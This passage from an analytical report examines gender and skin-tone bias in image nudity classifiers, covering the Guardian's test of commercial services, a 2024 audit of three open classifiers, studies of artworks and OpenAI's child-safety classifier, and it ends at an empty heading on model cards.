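Google called the field "complex and evolving" and said that it kept improving SafeSearch. Amazon said that Rekognition only supplies labels and that content moderation depends on geography, religious beliefs and cultural experience. In the statements that The Guardian printed, neither company disputed the scores.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that her team had begun an investigation after hearing from the journalists, and that its initial results did not suggest that "those false positives" were disproportionately frequent for women. She seems to have accepted that the tool had made mistakes, since she called them false positives. She gave no error rates and did not say how many pictures the team had used or who had decided which of them were harmless. When the journalists went to test more photographs, they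 found that Microsoft had changed its demonstration page. Anyone could drop a picture onto it and see the scores in June 2021, but by July users had to open an account and write code.

Crampton's claim and the journalists' scores could both be correct. Suppose a tester collects 10,000 harmless photographs of women and 10,000 of men, and the tool makes these (invented) mistakes:

| Harmless photographs | Women: number | Women: wrongly flagged | Men: number | Men: wrongly flagged |
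|---|---|---|---|---|
| In underwear | 200 | 160 | 200 | 20 |
| Bare-chested at the beach or gym | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 140 |
| All others | 9,800 | 40 | 8,800 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |

The tool's false positive rate is 2% for both sexes. But a journalist who compared photos of women and men in underwear would find that it flags the women eight times as often, and would be right to call that a bias.

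*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports how often three nudity classifiers wrongly marked artworks as unsafe. One had nearly equal error rates overall, wrongly flagging 35.0% of works showing women and 35.7% of those showing men. Among works made before 1800, however, it wrongly flagged 50.8% of those showing women and 42.0% of those showing men. The other two wrongly flagged works showing women more often overall, one at 8.3% against 5.5% for men and the other at 7.7% against 4.5%.

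A bias can also go undetected because the pictures it affects are rare. If only 20 of the 10,000 photographs of each sex showed people in underwear, the same flagging rates would give 16 wrong flags for women and 2 for men. Adding the 40 other wrong flags for each sex would bring the totals to 56 and 42. The gap would be 0.14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and a company could truthfully report that its initial results showed no difference.

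The false positive rate also depends on which pictures the annotators consider harmless, and Abeba Birhane, a senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, told The Guardian that no "single uncontested definition of raciness" exists. If the tester's annotators considered all 200 women in underwear racy and all 200 men in underwear harmless, the 160 flags on the women would count as correct. The false positive rate would then fall to 0.4% for women and stay at 2% for men, so the tool would appear biased against men. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that straight men had labelled the vendors' training pictures. If similar people labelled Microsoft's test pictures, its check would have missed the resulting bias.

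The disagreement is partly about what fairness requires. One standard is equal false positive rates across everything people upload, and another is equal treatment of a woman and a man who are dressed alike. LinkedIn researchers Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* that there are "multiple mutually incompatible definitions of fairness", and argued that the choice between them depends on the product. Equal average rates across all uploads don't help a photographer of pregnant women, because she posts the kind of picture that the tool gets wrong.

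To settle the matter, Microsoft would have to publish separate false positive rates for women and men in each kind of clothing and setting, at its recommended threshold and a few others. It would need enough pictures in the rare categories, including at least several hundred of people in underwear. It would also need annotators of both sexes and from several countries, and would have to report their disagreements. Finally, it would have to state how common each category is among the pictures its customers submit, because the overall rate depends on that mix. Mauro and Schellmann could have narrowed the question by publishing the scores of all their photographs.

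No repeat of the Guardian's test on the three services is known as of October 2026, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Outsiders can audit such services. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) used benchmark data to audit four commercial moderation services, but only for hate speech detection in text. The nearest follow-up on images, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024), also found that classifiers wrongly flag women more often than men. It tested three other classifiers, so its result makes the journalists' claim more plausible but doesn't test it directly. Google and Amazon have replaced their models since 2023, so a new test of their services could show whether the bias persists but could not confirm the original scores.

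## The 2024 audit of three openly available classifiers

Leu and colleagues ran three nudity classifiers on more than 22,000 photographs of people and compared how often each one wrongly flagged women and men. Anyone can download these classifiers, which are not the ones Google, Microsoft or Amazon sell. Unlike the Guardian's test, the audit measured error rates on large sets of pictures that nobody had chosen for their scores. All three classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, but the gap ranged from almost 18 percentage points to about 0.01 points.

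### NSFW-CNN, CLIP-classifier and CLIP-distance

NSFW-CNN is a convolutional neural network, like Yahoo's open_nsfw. It gives each picture five scores between 0 and 1, for "porn", "sexy", "hentai" (explicit Japanese-style drawings), "drawings" and "neutral". Leu and colleagues counted a picture as flagged if its "porn" score was above 0.7, so a picture that scored high only for "sexy" was not flagged. The network was trained on an unknown number of such pictures, which a program collected from the web.

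CLIP-classifier uses a small three-layer network to turn the 768 numbers of a CLIP embedding into a single score, and a picture counts as flagged if it scores above 0.7. LAION, a non-profit that publishes very large collections of captioned web images, released the classifier so that users could filter those collections. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), the team found the training pictures by searching an earlier collection for images whose embeddings were close to certain keywords. Schuhmann (2022) warned in *CLIP based NSFW Detector* that not all of these pictures had been checked by hand. LAION reported that the classifier was right on 96.1% of a separate set of 3,000 hand-labelled pictures, a figure that *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) repeats. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, a tool for cleaning image datasets, also includes the classifier, so its errors affect which pictures stay in those datasets.

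CLIP-distance needs no training of its own. It compares the embedding of a picture, u, with the embedding of a phrase, c, by calculating their cosine similarity:

cos(u, c) = (u · c) / (|u| |c|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP-distance compares the picture's embedding with those of 17 phrases that describe unsafe content, and flags the picture if at least one similarity is above a threshold. In Bumblebee, a programming library that reproduces the method, each phrase has its own hand-set threshold, and there are three more phrases for "sensitive" content.

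CLIP-distance flags a picture that matches any one of its seventeen phrases. If every threshold were 0.20, for example, it would flag a picture that scored 0.21 against one phrase and 0.05 against the other sixteen. A single badly chosen phrase can therefore cause many similar errors, and outsiders can't easily identify that phrase because, as Leu and colleagues report, the developers had not disclosed the list. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP-distance to check its own output and replaces flagged pictures with a black rectangle. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) rejected this checker for evaluating generated images because of its "high false positive rate".

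### Photographs with and without people

One set of photographs came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a collection of about 3 million captioned images that Google gathered automatically from the web. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) supplied the annotations, which record the perceived gender, skin tone, age and activity of people in 18,889 of the images. The other set came from Microsoft's MSCOCO, a collection of about 200,000 pictures that researchers use to train software to recognise objects and write captions. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), paid online workers judged the gender and skin tone of people in 15,762 of those pictures. They rated skin tone on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale and saw only people who appeared large enough to judge.

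Leu and colleagues reduced skin tone to two categories, "lighter" and "darker". They used only images in which everyone belonged to the same group, so the comparison of women and men excluded photographs showing both. This left 4,037 images of women and 7,069 of men from GCC, and 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men from MSCOCO.

They also ran the classifiers on 11,685 pictures from PASS, a collection without people. CLIP-classifier flagged one of these, NSFW-CNN flagged 10 and CLIP-distance flagged 131. CLIP-classifier flagged 834 of the 11,106 GCC pictures, so whatever triggers it appears almost only in pictures with people. CLIP-distance makes many mistakes on pictures without people.

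The paper gives NSFW-CNN's rate on PASS as 0.397%, but 10 out of 11,685 is 0.086%. The printed figure is higher than the classifier's rates for men, which would suggest that it flags pictures of men less often than pictures without people.

### False positive rates for women and men

| Classifier | Photographs | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
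| CLIP-classifier | GCC | 18.530% | 0.660% | 17.871 |
| CLIP-classifier | MSCOCO | 5.123% | 0.798% | 4.325 |
| CLIP-distance | GCC | 5.545% | 4.112% | 1.433 |
| CLIP-distance | MSCOCO | 1.246% | 1.235% | 0.011 |
| NSFW-CNN | GCC | 1.248% | 0.211% | 1.037 |
| NSFW-CNN | MSCOCO | 0.832% | 0.237% | 0.594 |

CLIP-classifier flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men on GCC, and more than six times as often on MSCOCO. NSFW-CNN flagged few pictures overall, but it still flagged women about six times as often as men on GCC and three and a half times as often on MSCOCO. These ratios are rough because they come from about 50 pictures of women and 15 of men on GCC, and 30 and 19 on MSCOCO.

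CLIP-distance, which millions of people have encountered through Stable Diffusion, is an exception to the claim that nudity classifiers are many times more likely to flag women. Its gap on GCC has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the gap is probably real but could be quite small. On MSCOCO, it flagged 45 pictures of women and 99 of men, which works out to practically the same rate for each.

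The GCC figures are slightly inconsistent. The rates for CLIP-classifier imply about 748 flagged pictures of women and 47 of men, or 795 in total, but the paper reports 834 for the same 11,106 images. There are smaller discrepancies for NSFW-CNN (65 against 68) and CLIP-distance (515 against 520), and none for MSCOCO. The mistake doesn't threaten the result, because even if all 39 missing flags were for pictures of men, the men's rate would be 1.2% instead of 0.66% and the gap would still be over 17 points.

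A bigger worry is that some of these flags may have been correct. Leu and colleagues treated every image in both collections as safe for work, so every flag counted as a false positive. They suggested that GCC, which was collected more loosely, may contain more pictures that resemble NSFW ones. They looked through the flagged pictures and found that most of the women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for the camera, but they did not publish a count. Still, a few correct flags could not explain the gap between women and men. CLIP-classifier flagged 748 pictures of women and would have flagged 27 at the men's rate, so about 720 of those pictures would have to be unsuitable for work to bring the two rates level.

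CLIP-classifier flags men at nearly the same rate in the two collections (0.66% and 0.80%), but it flags women more than three times as often on GCC as on MSCOCO. It therefore can't be adding a fixed penalty for being a woman. Something about the women's pictures in GCC leads it to flag them more often, probably dress and pose, since the pictures of women that websites choose to publish may well be more glamorous than everyday snapshots. PHASE, the set of GCC annotations, records what each person is doing, so it would be possible to compare women and men doing the same activity, such as playing sports. The audit doesn't make that comparison, and neither set of annotations it used lists clothing.

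LAION's figure of 96.1% accuracy is compatible with all of this, since it means about 117 errors in 3,000 pictures, and most of those could have been on pictures of women.

### Lighter and darker skin

All three classifiers wrongly flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in computer vision, where systems make more errors on darker-skinned people. It is consistent with older skin-colour detectors, which marked less skin on darker faces.

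On GCC, the lighter-skinned group had 8,607 images and the darker-skinned group had 1,048, very few of which were flagged. The last column gives Wilson intervals, which suit small counts.

| Classifier, GCC | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Darker-skin images flagged | 95% interval for darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.732% | 0.095% | 1 | 0.02% to 0.54% |
| CLIP-classifier | 8.354% | 1.908% | 20 | 1.24% to 2.93% |
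| CLIP-distance | 5.193% | 1.622% | 17 | 1.02% to 2.58% |

Leu and colleagues advised caution because they had eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. This imbalance makes the darker-skin rates imprecise but doesn't bias them. In each row, the lighter-skin rate lies outside the interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although for NSFW-CNN this conclusion depends on a single image.

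The gaps on MSCOCO are in the same direction but smaller. CLIP-classifier flagged 2.351% of images of lighter-skinned people and 1.178% of images of darker-skinned people, and CLIP-distance flagged 1.590% and 0.736%. NSFW-CNN flagged 0.489% and 0.221%, but the lower rate represents only three flagged images, too few to establish a difference between the groups.

Before concluding that the classifiers react to skin tone, it's worth checking the gender mix. If the darker-skinned images mostly showed men, CLIP-classifier would flag fewer of them even if it took no notice of skin. Let w be the share of a group's images that show women. At the reported rates for GCC, the group's false positive rate would be

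w × 18.53% + (1 − w) × 0.66%

Setting this equal to 1.908% gives a share of women of w = 7% for the darker-skinned images, and setting it equal to 8.354% gives w = 43% for the lighter-skinned ones. Gender would therefore explain the whole gap only if the shares of women differed this much. Women made up 36% of the GCC images in the gender comparison, so 43% is believable and 7% looks low, though web pictures of darker-skinned people could lean heavily towards male athletes, for instance. A smaller imbalance would explain part of the gap. If women made up 25% of the darker-skinned images and 37% of the lighter-skinned ones, the formula would give 5.1% and 7.3%, a difference about a third as large as the one observed.

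Gender mix does not explain the skin-tone gap for CLIP-distance. That classifier flagged 4.1% of the men in GCC. At that rate, it would have flagged about 43 of the 1,048 darker-skinned images even if all of them showed men, but it flagged only 17. On MSCOCO, it flagged women and men at the same rate, so gender mix could not have produced the gap found there.

These calculations are approximate because the images in the gender and skin-tone comparisons only partly overlap. They still suggest that something besides gender lowers the rate for darker-skinned people, at least in CLIP-distance. It could be skin tone itself or differences in dress, setting or how closely the photographer framed the face. Separate rates for lighter- and darker-skinned women and men would have narrowed this down a lot. The paper doesn't report them, though Leu and colleagues had the annotations to calculate them.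 Most of the evidence on this question has to come from other studies of skin tone and nudity scores.

### Age

Only the GCC images have age annotations. Again the classifiers disagree:

| Classifier, GCC | 0–14 (745 images) | 15–29 (2,535) | 30–64 (2,980) | 65 and over (223) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.074% | 0.907% | 0.369% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 1.208% | 12.308% | 3.523% | 0% |
| CLIP-distance | 9.128% | 6.785% | 3.993% | 5.830% |

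Leu and colleagues' table shows that children had the highest rate in NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance. Their text names CLIP-classifier instead of CLIP-distance, but in the table CLIP-classifier flagged children less often than either group of adults under 65. Children's highest rate in NSFW-CNN means little because it is based on 8 flagged pictures.

CLIP-distance's result is firmer, because it flagged 68 of the 745 pictures of children. Many of the children flagged by the three classifiers were babies who were naked or wearing only a nappy, which suggests that bare skin is a cue. CLIP-classifier's results are harder to explain by bare skin, because it flagged very few of the children but one in eight of the pictures of people aged 15 to 29. Young women probably account for most of those flags, but the paper doesn't break down the results by age and gender together here either.

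### Heat maps of flagged pictures

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find out which parts of a picture triggered each classifier. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which traces a score back through the network to the regions that contributed most to it. For the two classifiers built on CLIP they used RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of a picture and records how the score changes. If hiding a region consistently lowers the score, that region contributed to it.

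NSFW-CNN often flagged images of people eating, especially women, and its heat maps centred on the mouth and face. It also flagged close-ups of hands. Leu and colleagues could not tell whether the network associated open mouths with sex or was reacting to the amount of skin in a close-up. Jones and Rehg's detector had trouble with faces in the 1990s because of the amount of skin in them.

CLIP-classifier's heat maps centred on the face in almost every picture. In one picture, a woman stands beside a man who is wearing far less, and the map highlights her face. Bare skin seemed to affect this classifier's output less than NSFW-CNN's.

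CLIP-distance flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts with nobody in them, and the heat map for the doughnut highlighted its hole. When it flagged pictures of someone eating, the trigger was mostly the food. Neither of the other classifiers flagged any of the pictures that showed only food. A shape that happens to lie close to one of the 17 phrases would cause such errors. They help explain why CLIP-distance has the smallest gender gap, since many of its mistakes have nothing to do with how people look.

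The heat maps are good evidence that CLIP-classifier uses women's faces, but they don't establish why. Leu and colleagues showed selected examples and didn't count how often each theme appeared. The examples for NSFW-CNN were pictures that it had flagged with a confidence above 0.9. A face may also stand out on a heat map because it is the most informative part of any portrait, flagged or not. Heat maps of harmless, unflagged pictures of women and men would have provided a baseline. It would be even better to replace a woman's face with a man's, leave the body unchanged and compare the scores.

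The classifiers flagged few pictures of men, and Leu and colleagues noticed that many of these showed men with feminine or gender-nonconforming features. This suggests that the classifiers respond to signs of femininity and not only to bodies. However, CLIP-classifier flagged only about 47 men on GCC and NSFW-CNN about 15, and a viewer looking for feminine features can probably find some even in samples this small.

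### The nudity that the classifiers miss

Leu and colleagues did not report false negative rates because, they say, reliable collections of explicit images don't exist and downloading and keeping such images raises ethical problems. Without those rates, the audit can't show how often each classifier misses explicit images. A classifier can achieve a low false positive rate by flagging almost nothing, and NSFW-CNN, which had the lowest rates for people in the audit, might be doing that.

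Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) partly filled the gap in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* while testing their own classifier. They ran the same three classifiers, using the audit's settings, on 1,000 pictures of nudity. NSFW-CNN missed 14.7% of them, CLIP-distance missed 13.6% and CLIP-classifier missed 2.7%. Their results on a second, mixed set of images can't be used here because the printed accuracy and error rates are inconsistent.

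The classifier with by far the widest gender gap was also the best at catching nudity, which gives developers a practical reason to choose it. A stricter threshold for flagging images might narrow the gap without letting too much nudity through, but Leu and colleagues published rates at only one threshold. Poppi and colleagues didn't divide their results by gender, so it is unknown whether these classifiers also miss explicit pictures of men more often than those of women, as they would if they consistently scored women higher.

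### Nudes in art

Comparing nudes only with other nudes removes much of the problem that clothing causes. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, by Piera Riccio and three colleagues, does this with three more open classifiers: NudeNet, the OpenNSFW2 version of Yahoo's model, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble. The three aren't fully independent, since NudeNet's developer first trained it on 160,000 pictures that Yahoo's model had labelled.

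The main test used 3,173 artworks tagged "female-nude" or "male-nude" in the online collection WikiArt. About four in five showed women. Riccio and colleagues counted every work as safe, so any flag was a false positive. NudeNet and Private Detector each flagged female nudes more often than male nudes, by about three percentage points, and both differences were statistically significant. OpenNSFW2 flagged female and male nudes at nearly equal rates, and flagged over a third of the works overall.

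Results also varied with the date of the work. Among works from 2000 onwards, NudeNet flagged 7.9% of the female nudes and 1.0% of the male ones. Among works from 1800 to 1850, OpenNSFW2 flagged more of the male nudes (55.7%) than the female ones (45.5%).

These gaps are far smaller than those of CLIP-classifier. One possible reason is that clothing and pose account for much of the gap in web photographs, and nudity removes the difference in clothing. But the comparison is loose because the classifiers are different and the pictures are mostly paintings. Nudes of women and men also differ in pose, and perhaps in style. The three classifiers flagged 81 works in common. Eleven of these were by Zinaida Serebriakova, who had only 53 works in the collection, and three were by Amedeo Modigliani, who had 54.

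Riccio and colleagues also measured recall on 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. NudeNet detected 95.8% of them, OpenNSFW2 94.7% and Private Detector 72.2%. Private Detector therefore flags fewer artworks largely because it flags less nudity of any kind. It still has a gender gap, which is some evidence that developers can't count on a more permissive classifier to treat women and men alike.

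For a final test, the activist group Don't Delete Art supplied 143 contemporary works that social media platforms or other online services had censored. The classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of these. Riccio and colleagues then tried a variant of CLIP-distance that compares a picture with phrases for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity", as well as phrases for pornography. With five phrases of each kind, it passed 84.7% of the censored works but flagged only 82.8% of the pornography.

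### Later papers that cite or reuse the audit

No known study had repeated the audit by October 2026, on these classifiers or newer ones. Several later papers treat its conclusion as settled and cite it as a caveat on their own measurements. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) studied CivitAI, a site where people share AI-generated images. CivitAI had rated 85.44% of the sampled images of women above the mildest level, compared with 73.66% of those of men. The site bases its ratings on Amazon's Rekognition, some unnamed open classifiers and human review. The paper cites Leu and colleagues to warn that classifier bias may have widened the difference.

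*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran what appears to be NSFW-CNN on generated images of women and men, and acknowledged that such detectors tend to flag women more often. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) notes only that NSFW classifiers "may disproportionately flag certain identities or bodies". Acknowledging the bias does not correct for it, and a correction based on NSFW-CNN's false positive rates for women and men may be unreliable because those rates come from photographs rather than generated images.

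## Whether darker skin raises or lowers a nudity score

Critics make two claims about nudity classifiers and darker skin, and often conflate them. The first is that the classifiers score darker-skinned people as more sexual and so flag too many of their harmless pictures, and the second is that they respond less to darker skin and so miss explicit pictures. The better measurements suggest under-detection, though the largest gap comes from a classifier with a different task. The evidence for over-flagging is mainly a study of search results and individual complaints about platforms. Nobody appears to have published a test of Google's, Microsoft's or Amazon's nudity scores by skin tone.

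### One threshold and two kinds of error

A downward shift in one group's scores lowers both its false positive rate and its recall, and a simple model shows by how much. Most classifiers first compute an unbounded number and then squeeze it into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose that this first number averages 0 for harmless pictures and 3 for explicit ones, and that both kinds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If t is the threshold and s is the amount by which a group's scores are shifted downwards, then

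recall = Φ(3 − s − t)

false positive rate = Φ(−s − t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its average. The table uses a threshold of 2 for everyone. All the numbers are invented.

| Scores for darker-skinned people, compared with lighter-skinned people | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 84% | 2.3% |
| All pictures 0.7 lower | 62% | 0.35% |
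| All pictures 0.7 higher | 96% | 9.7% |
| Explicit pictures 0.7 lower, harmless ones the same | 62% | 2.3% |
| Explicit pictures 0.7 lower, harmless ones 0.3 higher | 62% | 4.5% |

If darker skin shifts all scores in the same direction, a classifier can over-flag harmless pictures of darker-skinned people or miss more of the explicit ones, but not both. The two errors can occur together only if the classifier is worse at telling explicit from harmless pictures for that group, as in the last row. Identifying which row describes a real product requires both error rates for each group, and most studies report only one.

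The 2024 audit of three open classifiers found lower false positive rates for darker-skinned people but didn't measure recall, so the low rates don't establish that the classifiers treat them favourably. In the second row, the classifier also has a low false positive rate, but it misses 38% of explicit pictures.

### OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse

The clearest recall figures by race come from OpenAI's (2026) model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. A model card is a short document on a model's design, intended use and performance. According to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card.

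Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the classifier would miss about 387 tagged as Black and between 97 and 155 in each of the other groups, so it was two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as Black. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 100 test images in each group, the 23-point gap between the Black group and the group with the next-highest miss rate would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

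The scores matter even without a strict cut-off. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the classifier produces risk scores that help human reviewers decide which images to examine first. An image scored too low may be reviewed late or not at all.

This task differs from detecting nudity because the classifier has to respond to the person's apparent age as well as to sexual content. If it tended to overestimate the age of Black children, it would miss more of these images even if it detected nudity equally well on all skin tones. The recall figures can't separate errors in judging age from errors in detecting nudity. A third possible explanation is that the training data contained too few images tagged as Black.

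Some other child-safety tools do depend directly on nudity classifiers. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to find abuse images that nobody has identified before. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed abuse material, as OpenAI did with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects reports of such material. Others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, which means they don't have to handle illegal images.

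A system that combines an age estimator with a nudity detector catches an image only if both work. Suppose the age estimate is right 90% of the time for everyone, but the nudity detector finds 90% of nude images of lighter-skinned people and 70% of nude images of darker-skinned people. If their errors are independent, the system catches 81% of the images of lighter-skinned children and 63% of the images of darker-skinned children. François and colleagues say that a safety engineer usually can't find out which approach a vendor uses, so a customer wouldn't know whether this problem applies.

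OpenAI's recall figures come from a test set, and Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that protection is unequal only if that set is "true to life". They also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. People tagged as Black vary widely in skin tone, and some people in other groups have dark skin, so a gap between racial tags is only indirect evidence about skin tone. Sorting the same images by skin tone might show a larger or smaller gap.

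ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) lists further limits that OpenAI acknowledged. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, OpenAI had not tested it on video, and the share of its flags that are correct can differ greatly between the test set and real uploads. ROOST, which makes free safety software, has an interest in the classifier because it had built it into its review tool, Coop, but these points count against the classifier.

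OpenAI's early partners reported varying results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, while invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things, since a company may have reasons not to ban someone after a correct flag. OpenAI also estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images.

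None of these is a false positive rate, the share of harmless pictures that the classifier flagged. The 72% is precision, the share of flags that were correct, and it combines all racial groups. If the classifier scores all images of Black children too low, it should also wrongly flag fewer harmless pictures of them. If it is only worse at recognising abuse of Black children, their false positive rate could be the same as everyone else's or higher.

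Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases in competing classifiers, partly because of earlier research on text moderation and image filtering. For images, they cite the 2024 audit, which measured only wrong flags, so it can't show that other classifiers miss more images of Black children. Their more cautious remark is easier to defend. They say nobody can know whether competitors do better, because competitors publish no such figures.

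### Search results for Brazilian and Dominican women

The strongest apparent evidence of over-flagging comes from DW's 2021 investigation of Google's image search. Google's SafeSearch marked over 40% of the pictures in the results for Brazilian and Dominican women as likely to be racy, compared with 4% for American women and 5% for German women. These figures alone do not show that the software rates Latin American women as ten times as racy.

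But the share of pictures that SafeSearch marks depends on what the search engine returns as well as on how SafeSearch scores it. If r is the share of the results that really are racy,

share marked = r × recall + (1 − r) × false positive rate

If SafeSearch had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% for every group, it would mark 41% of the results as racy in a search where 44% were, and 4% in a search where 2% were. DW's figures could therefore have come from a classifier that treats all groups alike. If only 2% of the pictures were racy in both searches, SafeSearch would have had to wrongly mark 40% of the harmless pictures of Brazilian women to produce the same figures.

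DW's manual review makes such a high error rate hard to believe. The journalists decided that the results were still useful, which they probably wouldn't have done if nearly all the marks had been wrong. The review is weaker evidence against a moderate bias, because the article doesn't say how many marks the journalists disagreed with, and they knew the software had already marked the pictures they were judging. They may also have shared some of the software's biases.

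If SafeSearch responds less to darker skin, it may also have missed racy pictures of Brazilian and Dominican women, and the review would not have caught those errors. The true difference between the searches would then be larger than DW reported.

The comparison between English and Portuguese searches for Brazilian women is more informative. SafeSearch marked 41 pictures in the English results but only 9 of the 100 in the Portuguese results. If it wrongly marked 40% of harmless pictures of these women, it should have marked about 40 of the Portuguese results too. Most of the 41 must therefore come from what Google shows people who search in English. This assumes that the women in the two sets look broadly alike, which DW cannot check because it grouped the pictures by search phrase and has no figures for skin tone.

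The 9 pictures in the Portuguese results, about 9%, are still a larger share than the 4% for American women. But with about 100 pictures in each search, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it may be due to chance.

The pattern across countries doesn't follow skin tone either. SafeSearch also marked more pictures for "Ukrainian women" than for "American women", and most Ukrainian women are light-skinned. DW found a more likely explanation in the websites that hosted the pictures. Its journalists searched the titles of the results for words such as "marry", "dating" and "hottest", then checked by hand whether the sites objectified women. Of the first 100 results for "Ukrainian women", 61 led to such sites, compared with 16 for "German women". Many of those sites belonged to international marriage agencies that sell introductions to Western men.

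That count didn't use SafeSearch, so a bias in SafeSearch's scores can't have affected it. *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, an audit of Google's text results about national and gender groups, can't have been affected either. It also found that the results sexualised women. Google told DW that its image results contained negative stereotypes from the web and that the problem "disparately impacts women and women of color".

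A classifier could still become biased if a developer trained it on pictures and text from the websites in these search results. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* cites a Bloomberg News finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in the training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion included explicit terms. A classifier that learned from such captions might score Latina women higher whatever they were wearing. This is a good reason to test whether classifiers over-flag Latina women, but DW's figures can't serve as that test.

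### Nyome Nicholas-Williams and Instagram

In the summer of 2020, Instagram repeatedly removed a photograph of Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black plus-size model from London, with her arms wrapped around her bare breasts. She and her supporters said that Instagram left up more revealing pictures of thin white women, and they campaigned by reposting the photograph. That October, Instagram relaxed a rule against squeezing breasts to clearly allow people to hug, cup or hold their own.

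The case is evidence that Instagram's moderation treated her unfairly, but it is weak evidence about software. A human reviewer could have removed the photograph under the old rule, which was likely to affect women with large breasts more because they can hardly cover their breasts with their arms without pressing on them. Other users may also have reported the picture. The repeated removals don't show that a classifier kept flagging it, either. Platforms can use matching software to find copies of a picture they have already removed, so one person's decision could have led to all the later removals.

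Even if a classifier was responsible, her case wouldn't show whether it reacted to her skin tone, her size or her pose. A tester would need photographs of thin and plus-size women, both Black and white, in the same pose and with the same amount of skin showing. The tester would have to run them through a classifier directly to see whether skin tone changed the score, because posting them on Instagram would show only whether the platform as a whole treated them differently.

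### Darker-skinned women

Average results for darker-skinned people can hide how classifiers treat darker-skinned women. Most classifiers score women higher than men, and some may score darker skin lower. If these two effects were equal and additive, darker-skinned women would be wrongly flagged as often as lighter-skinned men, and darker-skinned men least often. But the effects may not be additive, because a classifier could have learned to associate Black or Latina women in particular with pornography. That would raise their scores without raising those of darker-skinned men, and the average might not show the increase in a collection with many more men than women.

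The 2024 audit can't distinguish these possibilities because it reported results by gender and by skin tone, but not by the two combined. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* reports detection rates for each combination of race and gender, but for generated images. If the generator draws women of one group in less clothing, even a fair detector will flag them more often.

A useful test of a commercial service would compare women and men with lighter and darker skin, in the same kinds of clothing, at several thresholds. It would need several thousand harmless photographs in each group to reliably detect a gap between false positive rates of 1% and 2%. Measuring recall would also require explicit pictures of adults from every group, which are much harder to collect lawfully and with consent.

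A paired test would be an easier first step. The tester could edit a photograph to darken only the skin, then submit both versions to the classifier. A consistent change in score over many pairs would suggest that the classifier responds to skin tone, though the editing might leave traces that affect the score.

### Separate thresholds for each group

One apparent remedy is to use a lower threshold for the group whose scores are too low. In the invented example above, suppose all pictures of darker-skinned people score 0.7 too low. Lowering their threshold from 2 to 1.3 would raise recall from 62% to 84% and the false positive rate from 0.35% to 2.3%, matching both rates for lighter-skinned people.

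The result is worse if the classifier scores only the explicit pictures too low. The same change would again raise recall for darker-skinned people to 84%, equal to recall for lighter-skinned people, but it would also raise their false positive rate from 2.3% to 9.7%, over four times the rate for lighter-skinned people. Changing the threshold can't make the score better at separating explicit pictures from harmless ones. For that, the developer would have to improve the classifier, perhaps by training it on more pictures of the group it handles badly.

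Any such scheme also has to decide which threshold applies to each picture. Uploaders don't usually state the race or sex of the people in a photograph, so the system would have to infer them. Google stopped returning "man" and "woman" as labels because it considered that inference unsound. The mistakes wouldn't affect everyone equally, since *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found that errors in gender classification affected some racial groups more severely. People whom the system misclassified would get the wrong threshold, and a photograph of several people might need more than one. Many people would also object to a company sorting their pictures by race, even if it did so to treat them more fairly.

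A company could avoid the inference by lowering the threshold for everyone. With a threshold of 1.3 and a uniform shift of 0.7, recall would be 84% for darker-skinned people and 96% for lighter-skinned people, narrowing the gap from 22 points to 11. But the false positive rate for lighter-skinned people would rise from 2.3% to 9.7%, or about 74,000 more wrong flags per million harmless pictures. That trade-off may be worthwhile when a missed image could mean continuing abuse of a child and a person checks each flag. It is harder to justify for a bikini picture on a site that removes whatever the software flags.

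### Model cards as a remedy

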